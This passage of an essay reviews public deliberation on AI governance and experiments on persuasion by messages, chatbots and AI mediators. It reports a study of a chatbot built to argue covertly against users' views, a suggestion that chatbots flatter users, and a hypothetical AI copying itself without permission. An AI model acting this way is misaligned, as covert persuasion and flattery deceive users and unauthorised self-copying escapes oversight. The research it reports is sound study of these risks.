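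The most serious problem is that decision-makers often ignore the results. Participants in the October 2025 national poll, for example, deliberated about Colorado's AI act. That same month, the state's governor assembled a working group of experts on industry, civil rights and privacy. They met in private and unanimously agreed on a plan to rework the act, as Clark Hill's *Colorado Working Group Agree on Fix for Controversial Colorado AI Act* (2026) reported in March. In May the state replaced the act with a lighter law focused on disclosure. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) notes that the original was due to take effect only weeks later.

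Supporters of deliberation can reply that politicians sometimes listen. In December 2025 the Stanford lab helped run a meeting in Washington on public attitudes to AI. Two members of Congress, Jay Obernolte and Ro Khanna, attended, along with people from Meta and Cohere. The Hoover Institution, which co-hosted the meeting, reported that both politicians talked about the need for public trust in AI, but not that either had changed position because of public opinion. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) has argued that institutions now hold deliberation back more than technology does. The Colorado case fits that argument, since the governor had asked for the working group's advice, even though the group had far fewer members than the poll had participants.

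Companies have a mixed record too. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans what principles an AI model should follow, then trained a model on their answers. Its outputs were less biased than the standard model's in some areas. But a small internal team wrote the new principles that Anthropic published for its model Claude in January 2026, with advice from a few outside experts and from Claude itself. The political theorist Hélène Landemore criticises this in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. She also advised OpenAI on a 2023 programme that funded ten teams to find ways of consulting the public, and writes that it never led to anything on the scale the company could afford.

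### A global assembly on the pace of AI

Landemore's answer is to consult the whole world. In August 2026 Landemore proposed doing so in three stages:

1. AI companies would use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should and should never do, and produce a draft within months.
2. People from around the world would discuss the draft with each other online, with AI systems as moderators.
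3. Countries would hold citizens' assemblies and, where possible, referendums. A global assembly, probably convened by the United Nations, would then approve, change or replace the draft.

Landemore prefers the slower stages but fears there may not be time for them. Most of the plan's weaknesses are in the fast stage. Chatbot users are not a representative sample of humanity, and the companies would be running a consultation about themselves. The AI systems that summarise people's answers also have their own values. Landemore cites an Economist investigation that compared 25 leading models with people in 88 countries and found that the models' values were often more extreme than the average person's. Landemore replies that many constitutions began by excluding people, including all women, and that later generations corrected them. But those corrections took a very long time, and the fast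 stage exists only because time may be short.

In September 2026, Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, argued in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* for a citizens' assembly on the speed of AI development. The assembly would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both AI companies and national governments. Landemore and Tang wrote shortly after Amodei and Sam Altman said they wanted to slow down. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had also asked the US government to support an international slowdown.

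Landemore and Tang's argument uses the stag hunt, a problem from game theory. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal. Nobody prefers the hare, so a hunter leaves only out of fear that someone else will. Landemore and Tang think companies and countries are in this position with AI. All would be better off if everyone slowed down, but each is afraid of being the only one to do it.

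Suppose a country values a shared slowdown at 10, racing at 6 and slowing down alone at 0 (all invented figures). It should slow down if it thinks its rival is more than 60% likely to do the same. That confidence would be enough without coercion, and Landemore and Tang think creating it takes verification and a witness that every side trusts. Amodei and Altman have promised to let independent evaluators see inside their companies, but the companies would choose the evaluators and define the dangerous thresholds, which is unlikely to reassure Beijing.

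The argument depends on the hunters' preferences. If a country expects the winner to dominate the world, and so values racing at 12 when its rival slows down, it will race even if it is certain that the rival has stopped. The dominance camp believes this is the case. An assembly could then help only by changing what governments want, and most governments have not asked it to. Landemore and Tang could reply that a lead is worth much less if nobody can control the winning AI, but a government will act on that only if it believes it.

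Citizens also may not be able to serve as the witness. Finding a hidden training run is a technical job, so Xiyue's objection to using assemblies for technical diagnosis applies here. An assembly could set the limits and decide how much risk is acceptable, while engineers checked for violations. The assembly would still need information from China and the United States, which neither country has promised to provide.

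Some groups are working towards a more modest version. Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign supported by the Ada Lovelace Institute and others, wants to make citizens' deliberation part of international talks on AI. In July 2026 it published recommendations for the next Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

Landemore accepts that no court could enforce the results of a global consultation, and in the August essay compares them to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which many countries violate but which has gained influence over decades. Countries that refused to take part might lose access to shared safety research or chips. This could work reasonably well for principles about what AI is for, since a norm that most countries follow most of the time does some good. It fits a slowdown less well, because a slowdown is a stag hunt, which fails if even one participant leaves.

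## What controlled experiments show about arguments, chatbots and AI mediators

A deliberative poll can't show which of its parts changes people's minds, but an experiment can, by giving randomly chosen people only one part. If breaking down a disagreement works better than presenting a good case, people who examine their own reasons and an opponent's should change their views more than people who only hear an argument. Nobody seems to have tested this directly on AI risk. The nearest evidence comes from experiments on short messages about AI, and on conversation and reflection about other subjects.

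### Short messages about AI risk

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four informal polls of about 570 Americans in total. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or leave humanity largely powerless, read one of eleven short arguments, and then estimated it again. In the main poll, of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% kept it the same. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points, compared with six points for the Harvard audience that spent an hour with Nate Soares.

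One of the eleven arguments was a decoy. The pollsters introduced it as a reason to think AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute a lot to producing music. Participants rated it the third most compelling, but it was the third worst at raising their estimates. So asking people how convincing they find a message is a poor way to learn whether it changes their beliefs.

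Counterarguments may matter more than arguments. In the first poll, which listed counterarguments under each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates, seven raised them and 12 left them unchanged. When the pollsters left the counterarguments out, estimates rose overall. The first poll had only 40 people, and the pollsters did not randomly assign who saw the counterarguments. But if the pattern is real, a message that works in an advertisement may fail in a debate, where somebody answers it.

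The appeal to expert opinion was the least effective argument. It gave 5% as an example of the chance of extinction that experts accept, and a reader suggested that this figure lowered people's estimates because many had started higher. The average first estimate was 24% and the median was 11%. The arguments that raised estimates most were about ordinary human activities getting out of control rather than hostile machines. Field's experiment with AI experts also compared messengers and styles, including an excerpt from the AI researcher Stuart Russell and a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner. But only about 22 people read each passage, so the experiment could have detected only a very large difference between them.

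*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans. Participants repeatedly saw sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk did worst. The researchers, who work for campaigning and policy organisations, conclude that campaigners should build support for regulating AI through everyday worries. But they did not record participants' views before and after, so they measured which messages people prefer rather than which ones change their views. The music decoy shows how misleading those preferences can be.

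Their advice could also produce a fragile alliance. A voter who wants limits on AI because of job losses might be satisfied with retraining and generous unemployment pay and lose interest in a treaty on superintelligence.

A message that makes people more worried may not change which policy they support, because some people, like B in the earlier worked example, oppose a pause mainly because they expect it to fail. To test whether messages change support for a pause, researchers would have to ask about the pause itself and, ideally, include a message about enforcement.

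### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

Some critics say that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi tested part of this causal claim in three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025). Some participants read five news headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, each with a short introduction. Others read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing.

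The catastrophic headlines raised people's ratings of how capable AI is of causing a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which people considered more likely than catastrophe whatever they had read.

One result suggested that reading about catastrophe distracts people from present harms. In the second experiment, people who had done so rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which just missed statistical significance after a correction for testing many hypotheses. In the third and largest experiment, the corresponding group rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. The second experiment's result was probably a fluke, but a small distraction effect remains possible.

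Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants about AI policy and invited some to sign a petition, but their article focuses on beliefs about risk. They report no follow-up, so the effects may have lasted only minutes.

The experiments also can't show what happens inside institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that they leave open whether talk of existential risk affects funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Even if a reader can worry about two risks at once, a regulator with limited staff has to choose where to assign them. The evidence on legislation and public debate that Swoboda and colleagues reviewed is more relevant to this question than any headline experiment.

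### What makes a conversation persuasive

In a conversation, a persuader can respond to a person's own reasons, which isn't possible in a headline. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI persuaders in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. In the first three, people rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with one of ten positions on UK policy, chatted by text with a persuader, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted about something non-political. The researchers report no results specific to AI risk.

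| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| The best tenth from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had chosen the issues themselves and spent about eight paid hours preparing. In coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. Afterwards they made about 50% more factual claims but showed no statistically significant gain in persuasiveness.

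The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it gives. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%.

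The researchers offer three possible reasons why more claims persuade more people. Each claim might add a little, a long list might look impressive, or a persuader who makes many claims might be more likely to hit the one that matters to the listener. The third resembles searching for the listener's crux by trying many claims instead of asking. If it is right, a persuader who already knew the crux could be just as persuasive with far fewer claims. An experimenter could test this by having people name their crux first and telling only half of the persuaders what it is.

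The study also has some evidence on whether asking questions persuades people better than presenting facts. In 71% of the human conversations, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, their partner's values, or open questions and careful listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-led ones. However, the persuaders chose their own approach, and the 71% includes both storytelling and listening. They were also all trying to change their partner's mind, whereas people doing double crux are supposed to be open to changing their own.

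Most of the effect had faded when the researchers questioned 2,782 people again five to ten months later. The AI's effect on this group's opinions had fallen from 12.9 points on the day to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. In the fourth experiment, the AI persuaded people to give Save the Children 14.7 pence more of a £1 bonus than canvassers did. When the researchers offered a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, they could no longer detect a difference.

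*Games That Teach, Chats That Convince* (2026) compared a chatbot with plain text carrying the same content about sustainable behaviour. People who used the chatbot were more likely to say the subject had become important to them. But the format made no significant difference to whether people intended to act or thought that acting would help. If the same is true of AI risk, a chatbot might persuade someone that a pause matters but not that it would work.

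### Open and covert persuasion

These participants had agreed to discuss politics for 15 minutes, which people rarely do by choice. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied something closer to ordinary use. They built a general-purpose chatbot, let people get used to it for four weeks, and then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups. In one group, the chatbot covertly argued against each person's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally over eight weeks. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them also had a single, openly persuasive conversation at the end.

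Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by about one percentage point, which could have been chance. The single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a more sensitive measure that combined three questions, the covert effect was probably real but only about a tenth as large as the open one.

Covert persuasion failed partly because it rarely happened. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in the covert group never saw a mention of it, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create openings. A passing remark in a chat about household budgets is also a much weaker case than a whole conversation about basic income. Even among people who did receive the argument, the estimated effect was less than a fifth of the open conversation's.

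The 21 points come from a survey taken immediately after the conversation, and much of the change may have faded since. They aren't comparable with Hackenburg and colleagues' figures, which are average movements on a scale. Someone who goes from 48 to 55 out of 100 has moved only seven points but may have changed sides.

People who campaign about AI may find it harder to reach an audience than to persuade it. A persuasive chatbot arguing for a pause would do little if hardly anyone opened it, and one that slipped the argument into other conversations would annoy people. Velez and colleagues found that participants in the covert group rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

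### Examining a view before discussing it

An experiment at Google DeepMind comes closest to testing whether breaking a disagreement into parts helps. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026), 1,173 Americans discussed a policy in groups of three. The policies were ending federal funding for public broadcasting, requiring people to work to receive Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), and letting police use live facial recognition.

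Everyone first read a neutral summary and gave an opinion. For the next seven minutes, some people talked to a chatbot that asked what they thought, which parts of their opinion they knew to be true and which they were assuming, and how an opponent might reason. It had instructions not to push them towards either side. Others answered similar questions alone in writing, and the rest watched an unrelated video. Then the groups talked by text.

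| | Chatbot | Writing alone | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their rating before the discussion | 30.1% | 23.0% | 17.4% |
| Average change over the whole experiment (seven-point scale) | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Narrowing of the gap between a group's most distant members during discussion | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.37 |

People who talked to the chatbot changed their minds earlier but no more overall. The discussion evidently had the same effect on the other participants as the chatbot had already had on some. Groups that had prepared with the chatbot converged most, but the published tests establish only that the gap narrowed in every condition, not that it narrowed more after the chatbot.

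The chatbot did improve the discussions. Li and colleagues scored each message with the Discourse Quality Index, whose criteria include giving reasons, respecting counterarguments and looking for consensus. About 62% of the chatbot groups scored above the median group in the video condition. Only groups whose members started on different sides benefited.

One reason for caution is that the same AI model, Google's Gemma 4, both questioned the participants and graded their discussions, so it may have given higher grades to the kind of reasoning it had just encouraged. The researchers compared its grades with those of another Google model and had people check 108 messages, and found good agreement.

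People who reflected alone by writing down their answers felt they understood the policy less well than people who had watched the video, but they took slightly more extreme positions. Double crux also begins with each person working alone, listing their cruxes, and this step may do some harm if the conversation that should follow never happens.

### An AI that drafts common ground

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler and colleagues (2024) trained an AI, the Habermas Machine, to mediate group discussions. Each member of a group writes an opinion, the AI drafts a statement that it predicts the group will endorse, the members criticise the draft, and the AI revises it. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators, and their views often moved closer together. The DeepMind chatbot, by contrast, only prepares people for a discussion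 that they then hold without it.

A mediator that looks for common ground does the opposite of a crux-finder. Suppose Maya, who wants to pause AI, and Luis, who doesn't, both endorse the statement "Companies should pass independent tests before they release powerful AI". Maya expects many models to fail, and Luis expects nearly all of them to pass. Their agreement is real, and a government could act on it, but the statement hides what divides them, which is how many models they expect to pass.

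The AI could also draft a second statement, "We disagree mainly about whether today's models would pass", and revise it until both people accepted it as a fair description of their disagreement. This would test whether an AI can identify a disagreement in terms that both sides recognise, which the podcast study did not test.

### Judging whether a change of view is an improvement

A change of opinion doesn't show that anyone's judgement has improved. In the UK experiments, the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with the listener's sense that their partner had lied or made things up, and false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones. Li and colleagues therefore treat a change of opinion as neither good nor bad in itself, and look at the quality of the discussion instead.

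Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, propose another standard. They argue that people who disagree about politics could still agree that a deliberative poll is a fair way to change one's mind. If a chatbot moves opinion in the same directions as such a poll, that is some evidence that its influence is healthy. The scoring works like this:

1. Take a set of proposals from past deliberative polls and record how far average support for each one moved.
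2. Ask new people for their views on the same proposals, and have them discuss the subject with a chatbot. A control group chats with it about travel.
3. Ask for their views again and calculate the average movement on each proposal.
4. Check whether the proposals that gained most in the polls also gained most after the chatbot conversations.

Here is an invented example with three proposals and three chatbots. The figures are average movements on a scale from 0 to 10.

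| | Deliberative poll | Chatbot A | Chatbot B | Chatbot C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licences for large AI models | +1.0 | +0.4 | −0.4 | +1.4 |
| Compulsory audits | +0.5 | +0.2 | +0.1 | +1.2 |
| A permanent ban | −0.5 | −0.2 | +0.5 | +0.8 |
| Correlation with the poll | | 1.00 | −0.97 | 1.00 |

Chatbot A has a perfect correlation with the poll, although it influences people less. Chatbot B moves people in nearly the opposite pattern. Chatbot C also has a perfect correlation, even though it makes people more favourable to everything, including the ban that deliberation made less popular. Because correlation alone can miss this kind of difference, anyone who uses the benchmark should also check the direction of each movement.

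In the real experiment, 4,088 Americans discussed proposals on climate, taxes, benefits, voting and AI chatbots with six leading models. The shifts in opinion were positively related to those in the polls, while the control group showed no such relationship. The six models had very similar effects. But the spread of opinion grew slightly after the chatbot conversations, whereas deliberation had reduced it. Unlike deliberation, the chatbots also did not narrow the gap between Democrats and Republicans.

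Averages can hide this difference. If half of the participants move up by two points and the other half move down by one, average support rises by half a point, the same as if everybody had moved up by half a point. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may be more likely than human opponents to tell people what they want to hear. They haven't tested this explanation. If it is right, it would matter a great deal in the AI dispute, because a worried person and a sceptic could each leave a conversation with the same chatbot feeling vindicated.

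A benchmark built on old polls can also penalise a chatbot for giving better information than the poll's briefing did. Hewitt and colleagues therefore advise investigating large differences individually, and they don't want companies to train models to maximise the score. They also warn that polls on fast-changing subjects like AI go out of date quickly. The benchmark can't assess a chatbot's influence on views about a pause until someone holds a deliberative poll on that question.

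Accuracy would be a better standard for the parts of the dispute that are forecasts. Before and after a conversation, researchers could ask people to predict whether certain events will happen within a year, such as a tester reporting that an AI has copied itself without permission. They could then check whose predictions had improved. This wouldn't settle who is right about extinction, but it would show whether a conversation had made people better informed or had only changed their views.

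### Who would join a discussion run by AI

These tools can only help people who are willing to use them. In *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) showed 1,850 people in Germany descriptions of tasks in running a public discussion, such as summarising arguments, checking facts and moderating. They varied at random whether a person or an AI did each task. People were less willing to join when an AI did it, and they expected the discussion to be worse. The effect was stronger among people who considered AI risky and weaker among those who saw its benefits.

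This would be a particular problem for a discussion about AI risk, because people worried about AI would be more likely to stay away if an AI moderated it. The organisers might then conclude that the public is less worried about AI than it is. Hélène Landemore's plan for a global consultation has this weakness because it would use AI moderators. Organisers could use human moderators for this subject, or ask everyone they invite how worried they are and check whether those who decline are more worried than those who take part.

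The German participants reacted to descriptions, and some might have attended anyway. Knowing that AI is involved may matter less once people are in a conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which labelling a message as AI-generated did not make it less persuasive.
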